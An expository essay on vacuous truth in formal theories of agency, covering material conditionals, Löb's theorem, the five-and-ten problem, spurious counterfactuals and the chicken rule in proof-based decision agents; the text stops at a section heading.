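# Vacuous Truth and Edge Cases in Formal Theories of Agency

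## Vacuous truth and how it enters a theory of choice

A statement is vacuously true when it holds only because nothing meets its condition. For example, a landlord without tenants can truthfully say that all his tenants pay on time. Mathematicians accept such statements because doing so makes the rules of logic simpler. They do no harm in most of mathematics, but they can in a formal theory of agency, which is a mathematical account of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose. Such a theory compares options by what would follow if the agent took each of them. Because the agent will take only one, the theory may have to evaluate a condition for the others that nothing in its model meets. It often still returns an answer, and the agent may act on it.

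### Conditionals, contradictions and empty classes

In classical logic, "if A then B" is a material conditional, with A as its antecedent and B as its consequent. The conditional is false only when A is true and B is false.

| A | B | If A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Suppose a friend promises, "If it rains on Saturday, I will drive you to the station," and Saturday turns out dry. He has not broken his promise, whether or not he drives. These two cases are the bottom rows of the table, where the conditional is true. But "If it rains on Saturday, I will fly you to the moon" is also true, simply because Saturday is dry.

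The truth table for the material conditional works tolerably for promises but poorly for counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives two examples about the singer Janis Joplin, who died in 1970 and sang against consumerism. "If Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is false, but "If Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food" is true. Both have a false antecedent and a false consequent, so the material conditional makes both true. A different truth table would not help, because any table assigns the same truth value to two sentences whose parts have the same truth values. An agent that weighs a job it will accept against a job it will decline needs to tell good consequences of the declined job from bad ones, and it cannot do so with the material conditional.

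A related principle of classical logic is that a contradiction implies everything. Suppose a club's rulebook states that guests may use the pool and also that they may not. An "or" statement is true if at least one side is true, so the first rule makes it true that guests may use the pool or the treasurer owes every member a thousand pounds. The second rule means that guests may not use the pool, so the treasurer must owe every member a thousand pounds. The conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* puts it, "could be absolutely anything at all". Logicians call this explosion. Some of them reject it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) covers the logics they have built to block the inference.

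Explosion and the bottom rows of the truth table lead to the same result. If a theory proves that an agent will not take some act, then adding the assumption that the agent does take it produces a contradiction, from which every outcome follows, good or bad. Equivalently, the theory already proves "if the agent takes the act, then B" for every B.

Statements of the form "every F is G" are also true when there are no Fs, because modern logicians read them as "for each thing, if it is F, then it is G". If nobody sits an exam, "every candidate passed" and "every candidate failed" are both true. In Aristotle's logic, by contrast, "every F is G" implied that some F exists. Programming languages follow the modern reading, so Python's built-in `all()` returns `True` for an empty list. Engineers call a successful check of a specification a vacuous pass when it succeeds only because nothing meets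 the specification's condition.

### Options, a model and a rule

A formal theory of agency has a set of options, a model of the world, and a rule that gives each option a value by looking at the situations in the model where the agent takes it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the usual form as

arg max f(a), for a in Actions.

The agent computes a score f(a) for each act and returns the act with the highest score. This procedure is reliable only if f has a sensible value at every act, including those the agent will not perform.

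Demski and Garrabrant use two invented characters to explain when vacuous truth enters a theory of choice. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so there is a fact about what each button would do even if he never presses it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her action is a fact about that world, and if she knows herself well enough, her model of the world includes that fact and so contains no situation in which she acts differently. Most formal theories put the agent in Alexei's position. Demski and Garrabrant's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which handles every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any world it models.

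The set of situations can be empty because of what the agent knows about itself, or because the environment rules an option out, as when a listed ferry does not sail in winter. In either case, the rule returns a default, which is the value its formula gives for an empty input.

| How the rule values an option | Value when the agent takes it in no situation | How the impossible option looks |
|---|---|---|
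| "All outcomes are good" | true | attractive |
| Least value among the outcomes | +∞ | attractive |
| Greatest value among the outcomes | −∞ | bad |
| Sum of the outcomes' values, weighted by probability | 0 | attractive if the other options score below zero, bad if they score above |
| Average value, using conditional probabilities | 0/0 | neither, until someone adds a convention |

The infinities follow from how least and greatest values change as a set grows. Adding a member to a set can lower its least value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The least value of the empty set must therefore be at least as high as that of any other set, and only plus infinity is high enough. The same argument with the order reversed gives minus infinity for the greatest value. An empty sum must be zero because adding an empty list of items to a bill should not change the total.

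A program that plans a commute can choose the bus or the ferry, and it counts each minute of lateness as −1. The bus will be 5 or 40 minutes late, with equal probability. The model contains no situation in which the program takes the ferry, so the ferry has no outcomes. A cautious rule, which ranks options by their worst outcome, gives the bus −40 and the ferry plus infinity, so the program chooses the ferry. A hopeful rule, which ranks options by their best outcome, gives the bus −5 and the ferry minus infinity, so the program chooses the bus. A sum of outcomes weighted by probability gives the bus −22.5 and the ferry 0, so the program chooses the ferry. In ordinary expected-utility theory, where utility is the number that measures how good an outcome is, adding 100 to the value of every outcome doesn't change any choice. Here it switches the weighted sum's choice to the bus, which rises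 to 77.5, while the ferry stays at 0 because it has no outcomes to add 100 to.

An option with no outcomes passes a rule that requires something of every outcome, but fails a rule that requires at least one good outcome. The sign of the infinity alone does not determine whether the option passes. Optimisation textbooks, for example, set the optimal value of a minimisation problem to plus infinity when no solution satisfies the constraints. This convention is harmless because smaller values are better in a minimisation problem, so plus infinity is the worst possible value.

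For acts that are in the agent's power, low defaults tend to be more dangerous than high ones. Suppose the model implies that the agent will not take a certain act. If the default is high, the agent takes the act, and the model turns out to be wrong. If the default is low, the agent doesn't take the act, so the model stays correct and no experience ever corrects the low value, however good the act would have been. Demski and Garrabrant also point out this loss of feedback.

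### Conditional probability and three decision theories

The last row of the table needs a definition. The probability of B conditional on A is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

With a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The probability of an even number given a seven is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. If an agent is certain that it will not take an act A, then P(A) and P(A and B) are both zero for any outcome B, so the ratio for the probability of B given A is also undefined. Some philosophers hold that conditional probabilities can exist even in such cases.

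Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. The value of act a is Σₒ P(o | a) × u(o), where u(o) is the utility of outcome o.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, whereas evidential decision theory evaluates it by what it is evidence for. They give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because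 the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box.

Updateless decision theory is a family of theories that goes back to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai. An updateless agent chooses an act or a policy by considering what follows from its algorithm producing it. A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might receive.

The missing situation takes a different form in each theory. In evidential decision theory, an act with probability zero puts a zero in the denominator of a conditional probability. Causal decision theory depends on what an act would cause even when the agent is certain not to perform it, so it needs an account of counterfactuals that still works when the antecedent is impossible. In updateless decision theory, the supposition is that a fixed program returns an output that it does not in fact return. If the program has no random element, this supposition is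 a mathematical falsehood, like 2 + 2 = 5.

### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

To study a program that reasons about its own output, theorists need a formal language that can describe programs and proofs. Many use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard axiom system for the whole numbers. PA's sentences are only about numbers, but formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, and every string can be assigned a code number. "There is a number that codes a proof of P from the axioms of PA" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate it □P, read it as "P is provable", and call the box the provability operator.

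PA's theorems are true of the whole numbers, so if P is provable, P is true. One would expect PA to prove this about itself, sentence by sentence: □P → P, for every P. It does not. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is in fact provable, and three years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb answered him with a much more general result. Löb's theorem is that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. In symbols:

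if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P,

where "PA ⊢" means "PA proves". PA also proves the theorem about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if there is a proof of P, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves. This is surprising because the conditional sounds like a modest assurance that proofs are reliable, and it seems to leave open whether P has one. Let P be "0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it does not prove that 0 = 1, so it cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. That conditional amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows: if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. In *Gödel II*, a set of lecture slides on computability, Norrish calls Löb's theorem "by far the weirdest result of the course". *Löb's Theorem*, an entry on the research site Alignment Forum, explains its practical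 use: anyone trying to prove P in PA may assume that P is provable and need only derive P from that.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof with an argument that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true ...". Assume that S is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and so does its antecedent, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. That conditional is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

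PA escapes the joke because its language has no way to express "true". It can express "provable", however, and Löb's argument runs on that word instead:

1. Coding allows a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P", or □S → P.
2. Suppose S is provable. Then □S → P is provable. So is □S, because PA can verify any proof that exists. Putting these together, P is provable. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
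3. By the theorem's assumption, PA proves □P → P. Hence it proves □S → P.
4. But that is equivalent to S. So PA proves S, and therefore also □S, and from □S and □S → P it obtains P.

Step 3 is the only place where the argument moves from "provable" to "so", and the assumption is what permits it.

Many papers on artificial agents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cite Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, and MIRI published an introduction by Patrick LaVictoire to explain why. According to the announcement, MIRI's *New report* (2015), the theorem isolates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. An agent that acts on what it proves can make a sentence P true by proving it. If PA can formalize that reasoning, it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. This holds even when P is a vacuous conditional about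 the better option, as in the five-and-ten problem.

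## The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is money. It knows its own source code and its environment's. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take this bill, I get this much", and takes the bill for which it has proved the higher payoff. The five-and-ten problem is that some agents of this design take the five without proving anything false.

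The design goes back to Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). Slepnev asked in what sense a deterministic program could do something other than what it does. In his model, a world program runs an agent program and returns a utility that depends on the agent's output. The agent searches proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if the agent outputs a, the world outputs u". When the search ends, it outputs the action paired with the largest u. In Newcomb's problem, it quickly proves that taking both boxes implies a utility of 1,000 and that taking one implies 1,000,000, so it takes one. Both theorems follow from the world's code alone, so the agent doesn't have to analyze its own code.

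The agent outputs only one act, so only one of these theorems has a true antecedent, and the other is vacuously true. This is harmless as long as the agent cannot prove which one is vacuous. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) explains that the consequences of each act then look like a consistent description of a possible world.

Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with seeing the danger first. If the agent can prove that it will not take the ten, it can also prove both "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and "if I take the ten, I get a million". A spurious counterfactual is a statement like these, which describes what an act would lead to but holds only because the agent does not perform the act. The Alignment Forum's entry *Spurious counterfactuals* reserves the term for evaluations that are too low and provable only because they are self-fulfilling. Low evaluations are the ones to worry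 about here, as with low defaults, because they lead the agent to leave the ten, and so the theorem remains true.

### The derivation

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the argument line by line (UDT is updateless decision theory). Let A be the agent's act and U the resulting utility, with U = 5 if A = 5 and U = 10 if A = 10. The agent reasons in PA. To keep its search from running forever, it has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. In the version below, asterisks mark the two steps that need an extra assumption.

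1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, which follows from the environment's code.
2. PA therefore also proves that this conditional is provable.
3. (*) PA proves that the agent finds this proof, and so values the five at 5.
4. Now suppose that PA proves A = 5. The agent takes only one bill, so PA also proves A ≠ 10.
5. From A ≠ 10, PA proves A = 10 → U = 0, which is vacuously true.
6. (*) The agent finds this proof, and so values the ten at 0.
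7. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.
8. PA can carry out lines 4 to 7 itself, so it proves □(A = 5) → A = 5.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5.

Löb's theorem removes the supposition in line 4, so line 9 holds unconditionally. Since PA's theorems are true, the agent takes the five. The zero in line 5 doesn't come from the environment, and the proof would work equally well with A = 10 → U = 3. But because the agent doesn't take the ten, A = 10 → U = 0 is vacuously true, and the agent has made no mathematical error.

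The steps with asterisks go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it and uses it". This inference needs justification because PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the environment's code. If PA proves A = 5, the agent could find a proof of either value for taking the ten, and its choice depends on which proof it finds first. So line 6 requires the agent to know that if there is a proof that taking the ten gives U = 0, it will find that proof before any proof that taking the ten gives a different value.

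Not every agent can know this. If every agent could, the argument would also work with the bills swapped. Suppose PA proves A = 10. Then it proves A ≠ 5, and hence A = 5 → U = 0. The agent finds that proof, values the five at 0 and takes the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 10. But PA has already proved A = 5, so it would be inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen's model agent shows how the symmetry breaks. It asks the oracle about the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order and keeps the first one the oracle confirms. Suppose it starts with 5 for the five-dollar bill and 0 for the ten. Lines 3 and 6 then both hold, so the agent takes the five. Line 3 holds because the oracle confirms the agent's first guess about the five. Line 6 holds because, if A = 10 → U = 0 is provable, the oracle also confirms its first guess about the ten.

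The argument with the bills exchanged fails for the same agent. Even if A = 5 → U = 0 were provable, the agent would never ask about it, because it would already have settled on 5. To show that the agent values the ten at 10, PA would have to prove that the oracle answers no to A = 10 → U = 0, which means proving that some sentence is unprovable. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so such a proof would establish PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove. If the agent had asked about 10 before 0, it would have taken the ten. Benson-Tilsen works out which orders are safe in general.

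### A valid proof from a bad source

The agent can also go wrong when something else searches for the proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that some act a yields u while any other act yields at most u, the agent does a. Otherwise it works on the problem on its own. This seems a sensible way to take advice, since the agent checks every proof before relying on it. In Slepnev's environment, act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields 10.

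There is a technical obstacle. The proof has to be about what the agent does when it receives that very proof, and no proof is long enough to contain a full copy of itself plus something more. Slepnev therefore introduces a program Q that produces the proof, so that the proof can refer to "Q's output" instead of spelling it out. Let X be the sentence:

*If the agent, given Q's output, does act 1, the utility is 5; if it does anything else, the utility is at most 5.*

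An outsider would call the second half of X false, because other acts pay 10. Q goes through all possible proofs until it reaches a proof of X, and returns that. (Q and X refer to each other, which programmers and logicians know how to arrange.)

Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof of it and passes it on. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and does act 1. The utility is 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent does nothing else. So if X is provable, X is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. Q therefore finds its proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

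The agent in this example doesn't need to know the order of its own search, because Q fixes the order by looking for only one sentence. Slepnev concludes that an agent cannot safely rely on an arbitrary proof searcher, even one that returns only valid proofs. Q is malicious by design, but he adds that a programmer could end up with a bad searcher by accident. Suppose the environment has to run a long computation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof that the other act is better must work through that computation. The spurious proof in favour of act 1 can skip it, because in that proof the agent never reaches that part of the program. If the programmer had innocently decided to look first at acts that probably have short proofs, the agent would find the spurious proof first.

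Slepnev also considers an environment that returns 0 after the long computation. Act 1 is then the right choice, but the agent may choose it because of the spurious proof. Testing the agent only on this environment would not reveal the problem.

### Short proofs and limited searches

Demski and Garrabrant use a simpler agent. It spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time, this agent takes the five, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If P is provable, the agent finds a proof and takes the five, which makes P true. Because this implication is itself provable, Löb's theorem shows that P is provable.

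They admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent treats the bills differently. It takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what taking each bill leads to, and take the better bill. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because it is very easy to prove that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10.

This fairer agent avoids spurious proofs because its environment is simple. Spurious proofs can also be short, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that they "don't get much longer when the universe gets harder to predict". If an environment provably pays the same amounts but only after a complicated calculation, a spurious proof bypasses the calculation that a genuine proof has to deal with, as in Slepnev's accidental case. Trying short proofs first is therefore a good policy in toy problems but a bad one in environments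 where an agent would find proofs useful.

So far the argument has used Löb's theorem in its ordinary form, which concerns proofs of any length. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and one might hope that the trouble disappears when it does. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that a limit does not prevent this kind of self-fulfilling proof. He writes □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If the proof system proves

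□_f(k) p(k) → p(k), for every k,

then there is some threshold beyond which it proves p(k) for every k.

How fast f has to grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when one encodes it as a number and proves things about it. Critch expects the increase to be only a constant factor in proof systems that make checking easy, in which case f would only have to outgrow the logarithm of k. The logarithm appears because a single proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, which takes about log k digits. When k is large, this fits easily within a limit of k characters.

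The theorem applies to Demski and Garrabrant's agent. For an agent that searches proofs of up to k characters, P(k) is the spurious sentence about that agent. If P(k) has a proof within the limit, the agent finds that proof or another one that favours the five, and takes the five, which makes P(k) true. This reasoning is the same for every k, so by the theorem P(k) has a proof within the limit for every large enough k. The agent therefore takes the five when its limit is large enough, though it takes the ten by default when the limit is very small.

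Critch's own example has a better outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within k characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it; otherwise it defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself and k is large, both programs cooperate, because "both cooperate" is another sentence that comes true if the programs prove it. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them got it right at first. Each program's choice depends on the other's, so it would seem that both searches should run out and both programs defect. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch writes that infinite computing resources "are not to blame for the weirdness".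 The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019), lists theorem provers and formal verification software among the systems his theorem covers.

### Whether the agent would ever find the proof

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, objects to the step from "the spurious sentence is provable" to "the agent takes the five". On one reading, the agent runs a general search and acts on the first useful proof. It must then know that no proof in favour of the ten comes earlier, and according to the post it cannot establish this. On the other reading, the agent looks only for the spurious sentence, so it either takes the five or runs forever. The step is then valid, but the result is uninteresting because the programmer has hard-coded the bad behaviour. The post suggests that the usual presentation may not distinguish two meanings of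 "the agent proves P", namely that P follows from the agent's axioms and that the agent's search reaches P.

The objection is correct about an agent that knows nothing about its search order, and Benson-Tilsen concedes this in his two marked steps. But any computer search has some order, and an agent that knows its own source code can know that order. Programmers normally think of search order as a matter of speed, since in most uses of a theorem prover it can't affect which sentences are true.

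Alex Flint's parable *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car* describes an agent that neither reading fits. A car can take a fast route, which arrives at 1pm, or a slow one, which arrives at 2pm. It lists every sentence of the form "if I take the fast route I arrive at X, and if I take the slow route I arrive at Y", where X and Y can each be 1pm, 2pm or 3pm. It goes through the list in random order, searching for a proof of each sentence up to a million characters long. As soon as it proves one, it takes the route that arrives earlier according to that sentence. By chance, the first sentence says that the fast route arrives at 3pm and the slow route at 2pm. The car knows that it will consider this sentence first, so it can prove that if the sentence has a proof, it will take the slow route and arrive at 2pm, which makes the sentence true. It therefore takes the slow route.

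The car's choice of route depends on which of the nine sentences on the list comes first, and each is equally likely to. If "fast, 1pm; slow, 3pm" had come first, the same reasoning would have sent the car down the fast route, with a spurious belief about the slow one. A commenter objected that Löb's theorem does not apply to a car that considers only proofs of up to a million characters, and Flint replied by citing Critch's bounded version of the theorem. That reply is right in principle, but Critch's theorem guarantees only that some threshold exists, not that a million characters is above it.

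Some designs avoid the problem. Slepnev's 2010 agent keeps searching after its first proof, then takes the act with the highest utility it has found. Suppose it had proved both that taking the ten yields 10 and that taking the ten yields 0. It could then prove that it won't take the ten, and from this that taking the ten yields any amount at all. It would find some enormous utility for the ten and take it, contradicting what it had proved. So if its axioms are true, it never proves that taking the ten yields 0. *A simple approach to 5-and-10* (2018) independently arrives at a similar rule. Its agent finds every provable account of how utility depends on the act, and takes the act with the highest value in any of them. The true account is always among them, and if a spurious one made a worse act look best, the agent would take that act and thereby refute the account.

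But a search for every proof never finishes without an oracle. A commenter on that post writes that stopping at the first proof brings the problem back, and that nobody knows whether a search up to some maximum length does too.

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) examines which kinds of agent are exposed to the problem. A satisficer takes an act once it has proved that the act achieves a fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7. It is safe because it relies only on a conditional about the act it takes, and that conditional has a true antecedent. A maximizer must also compare that act with acts it does not take, and the conditionals about those have false antecedents. Realistic agents seldom prove that an act is the best possible one, but the problem also affects a more modest agent that Fallenstein calls a "meliorizer", which departs from a fallback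 act only if it can prove that another act is better. If the fallback is to take the ten, a spurious proof that taking the ten yields a utility of 1 is enough to make it take the five. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer. Many sensible systems also keep to a default until they have a reason to change, so the asymmetry they apologise for is not so artificial.

The dispute supports a narrower claim than some retellings suggest. Some proof-based agents take the five, including some whose rules look reasonable, but others do not. The outcome can depend on details of the search that the agents' designers would not have thought relevant. A reply under the LessWrong objection similarly values the five-and-ten problem as a test for decision algorithms, in which one asks what the agent would have to be thinking if it took the five. The reply grants that a breakdown is "not at all inevitable",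 and that one often has to alter an algorithm before running the test on it.

### The wrong conditional or the wrong procedure

People who accept the derivation still disagree about what is at fault. Many blame the material conditional. The agent wants to know what would happen if it took the ten, and A = 10 → U = 0 does not give it that information. Benson-Tilsen writes that the truth of such a conditional does not result from any relationship between the environment and agents that take the act. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes the failure in the same way: once an agent is sure of its act, it also "knows" that any other act leads to something terrible, so it does what it was sure it would do.

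A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a case in which a vacuously true conditional leads an agent to choose the worse act, without any proof being involved. The agent receives 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2, and it asks an adviser how probable various conditionals are. The adviser assigns 99% probability to both "if act 1, then 1" and "if act 2, then 5". The agent prefers 5 to 1, so it does act 2. Both conditionals are then true, the first vacuously, so an agent that judged its adviser by the truth of its statements would find no error. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant regards spurious counterfactuals as one form of a wider problem that also affects agents that reason with probabilities.

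If the conditional is at fault, one would like a test that separates what Slepnev calls serious conditionals from silly ones. He admits in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) that he cannot say exactly what the difference is. A commenter suggested calling a conditional silly if its shortest proof works by disproving the antecedent. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a criterion by changing the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. The commenter also suggested calling a conditional serious if it can be proved without looking at the agent's code. But the agent's code is not marked off from the rest of the environment's program, so the agent may not know which code to ignore. The alternative is a different kind of conditional, which can be false even when its antecedent is logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals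 do not offer such a conditional.

The rival diagnosis is that the agent should not act on proofs about itself. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* argues for this with a simpler case, in which an agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or do something fatal, worth −100. Its rule is to do the fatal thing if it can prove that it will, and to drink coffee otherwise. Since such a proof would make the agent do the fatal thing, Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists, and the agent dies. This argument uses no conditional about payoffs. The post argues that the five-and-ten agent in effect follows the same rule, since for that agent a proof that it will take the five amounts to a proof that the five is better.

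*Pitfalls with proofs* generalises the point to a robot that always obeys proofs about its own acts, and argues that someone could use Löb's theorem to make it perform any act. One commenter replied that nobody can disobey a valid proof, so there is no choice to make. The author answered that the premise Löb's theorem needs is about what the robot would do if it had such a proof. Another commenter objected that a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" for every P is inconsistent. That is true, but the argument needs this conditional only for sentences that the robot's obedience would make true.

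Each diagnosis identifies a step that the five-and-ten derivation needs. The material conditional allows the inference from "the agent provably takes the five" to "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing", and the agent's procedure then makes it take the five. Blocking either step stops the derivation. The repairs are not interchangeable, because a better conditional would not help the coffee drinker, and a rule against acting on proofs about oneself would not help the agent with the truthful adviser.

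A third option is to avoid sentences about the agent's own act. The agent could instead work out what the environment would pay a simple program that always takes the ten, which is close to what *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes. The antecedent is then never false, since that program does take the ten. Benson-Tilsen agrees that one could evaluate acts this way when the payoff depends only on what the agent does. He keeps the self-referential version because he wants to understand agents that can deduce that another part of the environment is a copy of themselves and take into account that the copy will act as they do. The chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov proposed for agents of this kind, keeps the material conditional and changes what the agent does when it proves something about its own act.

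## Agents that act against proofs about themselves

The spurious argument about the ten-dollar bill depends on a proof that the agent will not take the ten. Nesov's chicken rule ensures that no such proof exists. Before comparing any actions, the agent checks each one to see whether it can prove that it will not take that action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Nesov's 2011 wording was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

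The name comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Here the agent plays against its own axioms. If they imply that it will leave the ten, it takes the ten and makes them false. If PA is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true, then PA cannot prove that the agent leaves the ten, because the agent would respond to the proof by taking the ten, making the theorem false. For the same reason, PA cannot prove that the agent avoids any other act, so the agent never applies the rule. But the rule does change what PA can prove about the agent. Since PA cannot prove that the agent leaves the ten, nobody can use such a proof to derive "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing".

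### The halting-oracle model

Slepnev published the rule as part of a complete agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle correctly answers whether a given program ever stops, and so whether a search for a proof would succeed. The agent works in three steps:

1. If PA proves, for some act a, that the agent does not take a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if the agent takes a, the utility is u". If some act has no such u, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
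3. Take the act with the highest u.

In Newcomb's problem, PA proves the true payoff of each act from the environment's code. Suppose PA also proved that taking one box yields 42. One act can't have two different payoffs, so PA would prove that the agent does not take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so PA would have proved something false. Therefore, if PA is sound, step 2 finds only the true payoffs, and the agent takes one box. In the five-and-ten problem, the same reasoning rules out every payoff for taking the ten except 10.

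Slepnev originally wrote that a wrong value would make PA inconsistent, and a reader corrected him. A set of axioms can be free of contradictions and still prove something false, so the argument must assume soundness, which is stronger than consistency.

PA cannot carry out this argument, because a proof that a wrong value is unprovable would also prove PA consistent. So the agent cannot work out in PA which act it will take, even though it has its own source code and the act follows from that code. Slepnev writes that the oracle keeps determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". This gives him a usable definition of the best act as the one that PA proves to be best, if there is one. His earlier agent had a maximum proof length that nothing in the decision problem could justify.

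The chicken rule is less secure for a real program, which has no oracle and can search for proofs only within limits. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it. From a scan of its own brain, the agent might prove that it will picture only a 5, without first proving anything about its choice. If it took the ten, it would have pictured a 10. Assuming that it takes the ten therefore leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. The post concludes that the chicken rule does not help, because the agent's proof is only about what it pictures, not about what it does.

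With an oracle, this objection fails. Adding a line or two to a derivation of a contradiction from "the agent takes the ten" gives a proof that the agent does not take the ten, and step 1 would detect that proof. With limited searches, the objection shows that step 1 needs a higher limit than step 2. Nobody has good figures for such limits. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have machine-checked the theory of programs that cooperate by searching for proofs about each other, but still lists the required length of the proofs from Löb's theorem as an open problem.

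### Which search orders are safe

Benson-Tilsen asked whether a well-chosen search order could replace the rule. His agent from the five-and-ten derivation has no step 1. For each act, it keeps the first utility on its list that the oracle confirms. The utility depends only on the act, and PA can prove which utility each act yields.

This agent values every act either at its true utility or at the first utility on the list for that act. Suppose it tests 0, then 3, then 10 for the ten-dollar bill, and keeps 3. Then PA proves that taking the ten yields 3 and that it yields 10, and therefore that the agent does not take the ten. This means PA proves every conditional about taking the ten, including the one with 0, so the oracle would have confirmed 0 and the agent would never have tested 3. The order of the utilities after the first doesn't affect the agent's choice.

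Benson-Tilsen derives the agent's choice from these numbers. Act A dominates act B if A's true utility and A's first-tested utility are both higher than B's first-tested utility. A tie-breaking rule covers equal values. The agent takes the only act that dominates every better act and that no worse act dominates.

Suppose the agent tests 1 first for the five and 0 first for the ten. The five then dominates the ten, since 5 and 1 are both more than 0, and the five-and-ten derivation still works. Given a proof that it leaves the ten, the agent would value the ten at 0 and the five at 1 or 5, so it would take the five. Although 1 is the wrong value for the five, the derivation only needs it to be higher than the first value tested for the ten.

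| First tested for the five | First tested for the ten | Value kept for the five | Value kept for the ten | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | five |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | ten |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 10 | ten |

In the middle row, the first guesses are swapped and the agent takes the ten. It still has a spurious proof, but this one is about the five and does no harm. A designer who didn't know which bill was worth more could not rely on this result.

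The agent in the bottom row searches utilities from highest to lowest, starting at 100, the highest it considers possible. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would value the ten at 100. It could value the five as highly only if PA also proved that it does not take the five. Either way, the agent would take an act that PA proves it does not take, so if PA is sound, it proves neither statement. The search order therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule.

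It is also the only order that always works. Let A be the act with the lowest first-tested utility. If a higher utility is possible, another act might yield it. That act would then dominate A, and the agent would never take A, however high A's actual utility was. An agent that knows only which acts and utilities are possible must therefore start at the highest possible utility for every act to guarantee the best outcome. Benson-Tilsen heads this part of his paper "Playing chicken is the only way to win", but the result covers only agents that have an oracle and keep the first value it confirms. It is still the best argument for the rule, because it rules out any better alternative within this class.

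### Searching from the best outcome down

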